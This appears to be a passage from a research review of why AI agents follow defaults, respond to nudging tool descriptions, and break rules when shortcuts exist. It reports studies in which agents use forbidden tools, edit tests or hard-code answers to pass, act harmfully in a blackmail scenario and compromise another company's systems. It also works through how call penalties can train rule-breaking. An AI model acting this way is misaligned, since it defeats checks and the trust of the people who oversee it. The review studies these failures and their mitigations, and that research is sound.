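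Wang's general warning in the prompt that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude, lowering the share by 12 points. But in ABxLab, one sentence about a user's distrust of experts almost eliminated the nudges' effect, probably because it stated what the user wanted, whereas agents given Wang's warning had to work out how to respond.

Suppliers have a strong incentive to keep adding praise. Suppose two suppliers offer identical tools and both praise them, so each gets half the calls. Wang estimates that stacked praise multiplies the odds that GPT-5.4-nano picks a tool by about 23. A supplier who stopped alone would therefore get only 1 call in 24, losing about 92% of its calls. Praise is worthwhile for each supplier as long as it costs less than those calls are worth, even though neither gains anything when both do it. Wang therefore recommends that registries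 show tools' limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and shuffle the order of tools, but has not tested a full registry that does this.

### A definition of nudges for machines

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) give a formal account of this kind of influence in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. A mecha-nudge is a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without materially worsening the choice for people. A seller may produce one by accident when copying a successful rival's wording.

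They distinguish mecha-nudges from prompt injection and search engine optimisation. Prompt injection hides commands in text to take control of the model, and often removes options the model would otherwise have had. Search engine optimisation changes what a search engine shows, but a person still makes the decision. By these definitions, plain praise in a tool's description is a mecha-nudge, while a description that tells the model to call the tool whenever possible is close to prompt injection.

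The theory starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic model in which one party influences another by choosing what information to reveal. This changes the second party's beliefs, and therefore its best action, without changing its options or payoffs. Calculating this exactly is impractical for free text, so Frey and Ethayarajh measure how much information a particular kind of model can use. For example, an encrypted sentence still contains all its information, but a translator without the key can't use it.

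The calculation compares two predictions of an agent's decision, one made with the text and one without:

usable information = *H*(decision) − *H*(decision given the text)

*H* is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the best available predictor gives to the decision the agent makes. Suppose an agent accepts half of all products. Without the listing, the predictor gives the agent's decision a probability of 0.5, so *H* is 1 bit. If the listing raises that probability to 0.8, *H* falls to 0.32 bits, and the listing contains 0.68 bits of usable information. A change in the text counts as a mecha-nudge if it raises the usable information for machines without lowering it for people by more than a set tolerance.

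Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass on each product, and the researchers trained another model to predict those decisions. Listings from before ChatGPT's release contained 0.645 bits of machine-usable information. Later listings contained 0.143 bits more, out of a possible increase of 0.355. That increase is roughly like raising the probability of a correct prediction from 78% to 86%.

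In a survey, the information people could use changed by −0.015 bits, which was indistinguishable from zero. When a model rewrote old listings, machine-usable information rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-written prose alone does not seem to explain the observed rise. But the data are observational, and the researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it.

The measure also reflects more than persuasion. It rises when a model's decision becomes more predictable, including when a listing makes a bad product easier to reject. Adding honest detail could therefore raise it as much as adding empty praise. To learn whether a description misleads an agent, a developer still has to check whether the agent's choices get worse.

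### Making the task easier

An interface can improve an agent's work even when there is no competing tool. The shop makes the refund agent's task easier if it rewrites the review tool's description so that the agent fills in the case number correctly, whereas adding that reviewers love the tool only makes the tool more attractive. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) takes the first approach, training a model to rewrite descriptions so that agents use the tools more reliably.

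In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of user and need an "agent-computer interface" designed for them. With GPT-4 Turbo, their agent fixed 18.0% of 300 software bugs using purpose-built commands and 11.0% using only an ordinary shell.

They then changed one part of the interface at a time:

- **Editing:** without a special command for editing files, the success rate fell to 10.3%. With the command but without its automatic check for syntax errors, it was 15.0%.
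- **Viewing:** showing 100 lines of a file at a time worked better than showing 30 lines (14.3%) or the whole file (12.7%).
- **Searching:** with no special search tool, the rate was 15.7%. With a tool that showed one result at a time, it dropped to 12.0%.

The last finding shows that an extra affordance can do harm. People often stop looking once they have found something useful, but the agent tended to keep asking for the next result until it had seen them all, which used up its budget.

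*SWE-agent* changed what the tools could do as well as how they appeared. Its syntax check, for instance, rejected faulty edits. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the capabilities the same across six sets of tools. Three models each attempted 65 software problems ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs in total.

Success rates were similar with all six sets. A likely reason for the difference from 2024 is that a shell could do everything these tools could. Newer models may also need less help with a shell, but the study did not test GPT-4 Turbo.

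The interface still affected reliability. Adding separate tools for searching, viewing and editing raised the chance that all nine attempts at a problem would succeed. That chance rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped mainly by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which would explain why the weakest model gained most.

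A tool that accepted searches in plain language led agents to read a wider range of files, including more of the relevant ones, but their final solutions were hardly more varied. A notepad for their reasoning made little difference, because the agents mostly wrote what they would have written anyway.

No format suits every model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared ordinary tool calls with having the agent write code. Writing code raised the success rate by 7.7 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 6.6 points for Qwen 3.5, made little difference to GPT-5.4, and lowered it for Kimi 2.6.

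It also helps to know what kind of mistake an agent made. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) separates misuse of the interface from failures during execution and from semantic misuse. A clearer format may help if the refund agent leaves out a required case number, but it probably won't if the agent fills in every field correctly and still refunds the wrong customer.

The format can also change how many steps and tokens a task takes. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents that wrote Python code instead of calling tools needed 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens for similar results, because they could combine several operations in one step. With the separate tools for searching, viewing and editing, the two stronger models took more turns and used more tokens, because the tools split work that a single shell command would have combined.

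## Which of the human reasons could apply to a language model?

Of the four human reasons for keeping a default, implied endorsement is the most likely to apply to a language model, because models learn from human text and human ratings to give weight to what a prompt suggests. Effort is second. A model does not tire, but its training may penalise long answers or extra tool calls. A reference point is less plausible, because the evidence is weak and could reflect imitation of human text. Inertia is the least likely, since a model produces an output at every turn. Familiarity with a tool from training, which is not one of the four, probably matters more than reference points or inertia.

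### Similar behaviour and shared causes

An agent that keeps defaults as often as people do may do so for different reasons. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tests whether GPT models reproduce people's status quo bias when prompts ask for more or less human-like behaviour. A model might reproduce the bias because it favours the current state, or because it has learned how people in such studies usually answer. Both would produce the same scores, and the difference might appear only if the prompt changed, for example to tell the model that most people in this situation switch.

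Researchers can also look for causes by testing a model at different points in its training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, producing a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and behavior that earns a high reward is strengthened. If the base model already has a tendency, pretraining was enough to produce it, but if the tendency appears only later, post-training is the likely cause.

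### Implied endorsement

A model could learn to treat a label such as "default" as a recommendation, because in human writing the standard option is often the sensible one. Post-training could strengthen the habit by rewarding agreement.

Most of the evidence comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how human ratings can increase it. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will give those answers higher scores.

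In the idealised version, post-training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the mistake. With β = 1, the weight on agreement becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, while the weight on correction stays at 0.8. The model now agrees 0.54/(0.54 + 0.8) = 40% of the time. If it had originally agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to just under 3%, so this kind of training adds little to the rate when the model already rarely agrees.

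Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Optimising for human ratings can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

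Deference in language models also has sources other than ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Post-training made some sources more influential but hardly changed their ranking. The researchers compared ten pairs of added sentences across four sets of questions, and in 196 of 200 cases the same sentence had more influence in both the base model and its finished version.

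This resembles implied endorsement because the source matters. But people have a reason to avoid an answer suggested by someone who is nearly always wrong, and no suggestion made any model less likely to choose the suggested answer. Even only stating that B was one of the options made models more likely to choose B. This effect was 50% to 100% as large as the effect of the professor's suggestion, so much of what looks like trust in a source may be a response to seeing the option named.

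Yao and colleagues also separate how much a sentence shifts a model toward a suggested answer from how strongly the model favored its own answer beforehand. They measure the strength of that preference as the log probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. A suggestion changes the answer only if the shift is at least as large as this difference.

- If the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 30%, the gap is ln(60/30) = 0.69. A push of 1 towards B is enough to change the answer.
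- If it gives A 90% and B 5%, the gap is ln(90/5) = 2.89. The same push leaves A well ahead.

This would explain why cues and defaults affect agents so strongly when the options are nearly equal. If a model only slightly prefers one of two similar cartons of milk, a weak push settles the choice. This would also mean that a model whose answer has a larger lead over the alternatives can keep that answer more often without giving a suggestion less weight. Post-training made the models' leads 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the model and the questions.

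The same claim changed far more answers when it came after the model had answered. "I think the answer is B" changed 12–52% of the finished assistants' correct answers when it came at the start, and 61–100% when it came as a reply to the model's own answer. Some assistants gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest ones. So for most of the models tested, a default that a user proposes halfway through a task may have more influence than the same default in the opening instructions.

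Models also copy human choices they read about. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. When the models read that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, they tended to favour Tenits too. They did much the same after reading that people had preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, even though that choice is no evidence that people like Tenits more, since anyone would choose the larger sum.

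Copying was less common when it lowered the expected winnings. In the first version, 37.5% of the runs favoured a guaranteed payment in the popular currency when this did not lower the expected winnings, compared with 17% when it halved them. If defaults work in the same way, agents should follow them less when the default is clearly worse. Most of the experiments on defaults did not test this.

None of these studies involved defaults, so applying their findings to defaults is an inference. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tests defaults directly. In two games, it pre-fills a choice that ranges from cooperative to harmful for the group, varies the sentence that presents it, and measures how much probability the pre-filled choice gains. If the wording governs how far models follow a default, as the title states, that fits implied endorsement better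 than the effort of changing the default, because rewording a default does not make it easier to replace.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the models in the study by Yao and colleagues were small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Larger agents may give more weight to a source's motives, since Wang's "Sponsored" label made a tool less appealing to most of the models tested. Implied endorsement is still the strongest candidate, because training could plausibly produce it in two ways and models' answers changed when researchers changed the source and wording of a cue.

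### Effort cost

A model does not pay for its own tokens, and nothing suggests that a long task is unpleasant for it. The money or time a tool takes can therefore influence a model's choices only through what it learned in training or reads in the prompt.

The simplest way to train a model to save calls is to subtract a fixed amount for each one:

reward = *s* − *c* × *n*

Here *s* is 1 if a grader judges that the task succeeded and 0 if not, *n* is the number of tool calls, and *c* is a constant. Suppose a developer trains the refund agent with *c* = 0.05, and that review takes three calls while direct payment takes one. Review then gets a reward of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the grader notices every broken rule, paying $900 directly gets 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, so the agent learns to use review. If the grader never notices, paying directly gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the agent learns to pay directly.

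Between these extremes, the two routes earn the same on average when the grader catches 10% of violations, which is *c* times the number of extra calls (0.05 × 2). If review took five calls, the grader would have to catch more than 20% for the permitted route to earn more. So a small penalty per call can train an agent to break a rule when the grader misses many violations and the permitted route is long. The example also assumes that the agent faces this choice in training. If a shop adds steps to its review tool after training, the agent's behaviour will change only if it learned a general habit of saving calls.

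In practice, developers often use gentler penalties. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for calls above a budget *B*, based on the number of calls in a reference solution:

penalty = α × max(0, *n* − *B*)/*B*

With α = 0.2 and a budget of four, six calls incur a penalty of 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.1, while four or fewer incur none. An agent trained this way has no reason to avoid a three-call review if the reference solution also uses three calls. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest searches that have produced a correct answer to each question and penalises only searches above that number. It was a response to the opposite problem, in which models rewarded only for accuracy tended to search too much.

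Training can make a model use tools sparingly or wastefully, depending on the reward. *ASTRA* (2026) compared two rewards in otherwise identical training runs. When the reward was the share of required sub-tasks that the agent solved, the number of turns grew until training collapsed. When the reward was the number of solved sub-tasks divided by the number of tool calls, the number of turns dropped sharply. The full method combines both measures.

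Other training runs also show no general tendency to save calls. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's average from less than one successful call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy improved too. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can make a model avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

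Some widely used models have been trained this way. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several published methods. Kimi K3's training penalises attempts that go over a token budget, which counts both reasoning and the text of tool calls. Inkling's training penalises every token, by an amount linked to the reasoning-effort setting. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models whose training used different length penalties.

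If these penalties had taught models to weigh effort against its benefits, the models would spend little on easy tasks at any effort setting, but Sun and colleagues found that they don't. They ran eight models on mathematics, science, terminal and software-repair tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the extra effort made no difference to success. The effort setting acted like a fixed multiplier on spending.

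Most increases were much smaller than 42 times. On terminal tasks, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Its model calls also rose from about 15 to 28, so higher effort meant more steps as well as longer reasoning. Part of the increase came from checking. In a sample of the repairs, all eight models did more checking at their highest effort level, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed.

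Turning reasoning off did not always save money either. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. It seems to have used trial and error instead of reasoning. A person who wanted to finish quickly would be unlikely to choose four times as many steps.

One shortcut also became more common at higher effort settings. In the original version of the repair tasks, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. If the model took this shortcut to save work, it should have done so most often at low effort.

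These results count against the human switching rule, in which a person compares the effort of one task with the gain from that task. They don't rule out a learned penalty on effort, because a model that has learned a penalty per token for each setting, as in Inkling's training, would also use more tokens at every difficulty level when the setting is higher. The agents ran each repair and terminal task only once per level, so chance could explain many of the individual differences.

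Step limits and context limits could also give an agent a reason to save effort. If a scaffold stops the agent after 20 calls, each call leaves fewer for the rest of the task. *Learning When Not to Act* notes that several training methods impose such a cap, and a model trained this way could learn to ration its calls. If a model hasn't learned this, the limit can affect its choices only if the prompt reveals it. Even then, the agent may handle the limit badly, like the coding agent that used up its budget by going through every search result.

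The effort of changing a default ranks second because its influence has a known source in training but could go in either direction. If effort leads agents to keep defaults, they should keep them less often when replacing them takes fewer tool calls. The basket and supermarket experiments never varied the number of calls on its own, and the effect could easily differ between two models whose developers chose different rewards.

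### The default as a reference point

A model could behave as if the default were a reference point without feeling a loss, if it gave losses more weight than gains in its choices. Researchers have tested for this weighting and for a preference for the current state or for inaction, which may go with it.

Yechiam and Tarabeih offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 coin tosses that won $6 on one side and lost a stated amount on the other. The loss at which a model stops accepting shows how much weight it gives to losses. A weight of 1 means losses and gains count equally. If a model accepts a $4 loss but refuses a $5 loss, the weight is between 6/5 and 6/4, and the estimate is their average, 1.35.

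With no other information, GPT-4o's weight was 1.09, and Qwen2.5 slightly favoured gains. When the models first read about an experiment in which people were averse to losses, the weight rose to about 1.24 for GPT-4o and 1.74 for Qwen2.5. When they read instead that people had sought gains, the weights were 1.07 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Qwen2.5. The size of the experiment, 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference.

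Reading a research summary that reported strong loss aversion in people had an even larger effect on GPT-4o, raising its weight to 1.79. The full paper raised the weight to 1.52, although it describes loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may just have been following that instruction. The experiment with fictional participants is better evidence of imitation because its prompt had no such instruction.

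A stable preference should not depend so much on what the model has just read, so these results fit imitation better, at least in two fairly old models. The human comparison is also uncertain, because one of the summaries estimates people's average weight at 1.96 and another, which Yechiam co-wrote, at 1.07.

Status quo bias is more closely related to defaults. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as fully biased if it keeps the current option even though an alternative has higher expected value. This is a stricter test than the one in the online supermarket, where keeping the selected product had almost no downside.

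Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction less harshly than equal harm from action. *CogBias* (2026) notes that experiments on people have distinguished it from status quo bias, and that researchers have linked status quo bias to loss aversion and the endowment effect. A model could therefore prefer inaction without having a reference point.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures omission bias with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for permission, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop them. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no. A model that answers no both times has chosen inaction in both versions,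 even though this leaves the deer alive in the first and lets the friend kill it in the second.

The eight models in the main test did this in anywhere from 6% of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B). In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model did it less. Five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%. Despite its low rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash was not always consistent, as it answered yes both times in 23% of pairs.

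Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The main models averaged 30% omission bias on these pairs, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full set. In an earlier study that they cite, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found stronger omission bias in models than in people, but used only 13 pairs.

The deer example also shows a problem with the test. Inaction is "no" in both versions, so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to format changes as trivial as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

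There is little evidence here that a language model treats a default as something it owns. Even if reframing the default moved the effect to the new starting point, as it should for people, the model could be imitating human stories about loss. Such a test would therefore show that the model behaves like people more than that it does so for the same reason.

### Inertia

Inertia in the narrow sense hardly applies to an agent, because it must produce an output at every turn and has no more convenient moment to wait for. The closest equivalents are leaving out an optional input and closing a task without checking a prefilled field.

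The best evidence for something like this comes from the supermarket experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, in which some agents may have kept preselected products without comparing them.

Coding agents often change code they should leave alone, which is the opposite of inertia. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports for bugs that had already been correctly fixed. The right response was to make no changes to the program, though agents could add tests or comments. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases.

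The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, and make no changes if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

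More reasoning effort barely helped. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 60.5% in the table also comes from extra-high effort, so repeating the same setting changed the result by about as much as raising the effort from low to extra-high.

Part of the problem was that agents did not check whether the bug still existed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the bug report, it recognised that the bug was already fixed in 91% of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 26% of those where it made unnecessary changes. Recognising this did not always stop it from changing the code. Claude reached this conclusion about equally often under the last two instructions in the table (80% and 81%), but it left the code alone much more often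 under the one that said making no changes was acceptable.

Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suspect that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always need a change. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently. Training can also reward restraint. *Synthesize and Reward*, for example, gives full marks for making no tool calls when a task needs none.

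"Action bias" may also be too simple a description. In 150 other cases, the code contained a faulty fix, and the agents wrongly left it alone 71% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 77% of the time (GPT-5.4 mini). These bugs were probably harder, because a weaker model had already failed to fix them. Still, the agents left faulty code alone at least as often as correct code, which suggests that they had trouble telling whether the work was finished. The instruction that worked best on correct code also made the agents more likely to leave faulty code alone.

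Repetition might also lead an agent to keep acting the same way. Because tool calls and results stay in the prompt, the model rereads its earlier actions before choosing the next one. If the refund agent has just paid ten small refunds directly, its prompt contains ten examples of direct payment when the $900 case arrives. Deleting those examples from the prompt would remove their influence on the model, whereas a person's habits would last from one day to the next.

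The evidence that models repeat themselves for this reason is indirect and mixed. When Lee and colleagues asked models to give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite, and then answer again, the rate of inaction, averaged across both versions, rose from 30% to 40%. It reached 57% when models gave a tentative answer and then imagined the situation with the default reversed. It fell to 14% when models reasoned step by step before giving any answer. The researchers suggest that a model may use later reasoning to justify its first answer, but the prompts also differed in other ways.

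However, the assistants that Yao and colleagues tested often dropped a correct answer as soon as a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". They did so more than half the time on the questions where they had been least certain. An earlier answer may therefore influence a model when nobody objects, but much less when the user does. Neither study involved a series of tool calls, so the case of the ten small refunds remains unresolved.

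### Familiarity from training

An agent may also favour a tool because similar tools were common or useful in its training. This resembles human habit, but the agent can have it before its first choice in a new setting. The small model that Blankenstein and colleagues trained on text about one tool is an example.

Rewards can have a similar lasting effect. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewarded a model for using image tools and then, in a second stage, only for correct answers. The model still made about three to five calls per question in the second stage, while a model rewarded only for correct answers stayed close to one. When the first stage rewarded every call, useful or not, the model made many redundant calls.

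Prior familiarity can also make a model's habits harder to change. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained two models to use a tool that crops and enlarges parts of an image. Qwen2.5-VL had little experience with the tool. Its tool use fell sharply when the tool was unavailable during training and rose substantially when correct answers that used the tool earned a bonus of 0.1. Qwen3-VL was already familiar with the tool, and its tool use was much the same whichever reward it received.

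Familiarity with an option is easy to confuse with the human reasons for keeping a default. The refund agent may have used many payment tools in training and hardly any review queues. If so, it could leave "direct" in the payment-route field without treating the setting as advice or trying to save calls. It would then tend to choose direct payment even when the shop had set no default.

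## Do agents break rules when a shortcut is available or the permitted route is harder?

Agents sometimes break an explicit rule when a shortcut is available, but the rate ranges from zero to 85% across experiments. The variation probably depends partly on whether the agent has a usable way to stop or report a problem, since adding one reduced violations in several experiments. Clearer rules often reduce violations too. Agents also seem to take more shortcuts when the permitted route is more work, but we found no study that changed only the amount of work while an explicit rule was in force.

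### A payment limit

In most of the experiments on defaults and tool descriptions, the agent was free to pick any option. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether agents would take a forbidden one, in a setting much like the refund agent's. Two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received requests to transfer money under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000. In some runs the model could only reply in text, and in others it had a tool for making transfers. The table shows how often each model broke the rules when it had the tool, counting both attempted and completed transfers.

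| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that giving the models a tool caused the violations. Their comparison can't show this, because a model without the tool could not transfer money, so its rate of forbidden transfers had to be zero. A fairer control would have let the text-only model write out a transfer for someone else to make.

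The abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but in the results, Mistral's text-only replies broke the policy for 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergency requests. Its rate for emergencies was the same with the tool, although that figure counts actions rather than written replies.

### Office work without a violation

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, got the opposite result with newer models. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Sol, 14 office tasks such as processing refunds and reviewing access rights. Each task was to complete a short queue of items, but one item could be completed only with a tool that the agent had but was forbidden to use. In the invoice task, for example, one of the five invoices had no contract. The rules required the agent to suspend it, and the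 prompt allowed only a manager to use the tool that would force it through.

In 840 runs, neither model ever used the forbidden tool. This was true at both low and maximum reasoning effort.

The true violation rate could be above zero even when no violations were observed. Xu and Wu divided the runs into groups of 84 for Terra and 56 for Sol, and calculated upper limits on the rate of 3.50% and 5.21%, respectively. If the true rate were 3.5%, the chance of seeing no violations in 84 runs would be 0.965⁸⁴, or about 5%, and it would be even lower if the true rate were higher. Sol's limit is higher only because its groups are smaller.

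This calculation treats every run as independent, but each group repeated the same 14 tasks several times. At the extreme, if every run of a task had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 14 and the upper limit would be about 19%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about these tasks than about office work in general.

The agents may also have had little incentive to break the rules. In some versions, the agent received a message saying that using the forbidden tool would count towards the goal, but usually only after it had set the blocked item aside. The message arrived while the item was still open in only 30 runs. The rules were explicit, the agents were allowed to set the item aside, and Xu and Wu did not vary how hard either route was.

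### Deadlines, long tasks and unreliable tools

Rules can be harder to follow when tools fail or tasks run long. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested this with a travel-planning task that had requirements such as a budget and room rules. In one version, they lengthened the task to more than 50 steps, compared with the 10 to 20 typical of standard tests. In another, the tools sometimes returned errors or incomplete results. Both changes reduced the share of requirements that the agents' plans met, and the drop was larger for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones.

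Some of these failures were probably mistakes rather than shortcuts. An agent can lose track of a budget during a long task without deciding to ignore it. Jiang and Tang also added a limit on how often the agent could retry a failed call, and unreliable tools give an agent more chances to exceed that limit.

They then built a set of 1,000 cases from travel planning, web browsing, general tool use and medicine. In the high-pressure cases, the goal conflicted with a rule. For example, a rule banned flights, but only a flight could meet an urgent deadline. The table shows the average share of applicable rules that each model followed.

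| Model | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% |

Jiang and Tang argue that the models gave up safety for success. That fits GPT-4o, whose success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0% under high pressure. But the rate fell in three of the five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it went from 66.3% to 58.5%. Those three may have been coping badly with a harder task.

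Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions did not help GPT-4o, which followed 51.1% of them under high pressure. Another remedy used a separate model call to remove urgent language and raw error messages from the planning model's input. Under high pressure, this raised the share of rules followed from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o.

In a follow-up, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, express the idea as a formula. In simplified form, it is:

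pressure = (work still required ÷ resources left) × urgency

Suppose the refund agent has 12 calls left. The first part of the formula is 3/12 = 0.25 if review takes three calls and 9/12 = 0.75 if it takes nine.

In their model, the agent picks the action with the lowest total cost. That cost is the pressure multiplied by the chance that the action fails to reach the goal, plus a fixed penalty λ if the action breaks a rule. The agent therefore takes the shortcut when:

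pressure × (chance that the permitted route fails − chance that the shortcut fails) > λ

Jiang and colleagues' equations predict that a longer permitted route makes rule-breaking more likely by raising the pressure on the agent. A longer route can also be more likely to fail, because the agent might run out of calls. Jiang and colleagues describe the equations as conceptual and not meant for calculating exact values. Their experiments repeat the earlier figures and do not vary the equations' terms one at a time, so the effect of a longer route remains a prediction.

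*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case, in which the permitted tool always returned an error. A forbidden tool would have completed the task, but the agents had received an explicit warning about the harm it would cause. Agents that refused to use it received increasingly insistent messages. They could keep refusing, but they had no permitted way to complete the task.

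Under these conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the measure of how often a model chose the forbidden tool. The score for o4-mini rose from 15.8% when the tool's name suggested harm to 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the tool did the same thing and came with the same warnings. The agents could take the same actions in both cases, so the difference came from the name, which is a signifier.

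### A legitimate way out

Several experiments have added an acceptable way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions said not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. However, the scaffold kept reporting failed tests and prompting the agent to try again.

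The researchers then let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The original instructions had already told the agents to stop, so the main change for GPT-5 and o3 was that the scaffold now included a way to do so.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some runs included a tool for reporting the fault, and some included a document that forbade changing the tests or writing expected answers directly into the code, so that the effect of each could be measured separately. The table shows how often the agents changed the tests or wrote in the answers.

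| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No written rule | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written rule | 9.7% | 5.3% |

Only the second row measures compliance, because the runs in the first row had no rule to follow. With the rule, the reporting tool lowered violations from 35 to 19 in 360 runs. The rule and the tool seem to work independently. In Gomez's statistical model, the tool alone divides the odds of cheating by 2.1 and the rule alone by 4.1. Together they divide the odds by 9.2, close to the product of their separate effects, 8.8.

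The percentages are probably higher than for a typical group of models, because Gomez dropped six models that cheated less than 8% of the time in a first test. With both the rule and the tool, six models never cheated, and the two that still did were both Gemini models. With only the rule or the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more often than with neither. The share of problems the agents solved correctly did not fall, so the reporting tool did not simply make them give up.

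Gomez also cites an earlier experiment in which a reporting channel reduced the rate of harmful actions in a blackmail scenario from 38.73% to 1.21%. Gomez notes that OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during an internal test, and that OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

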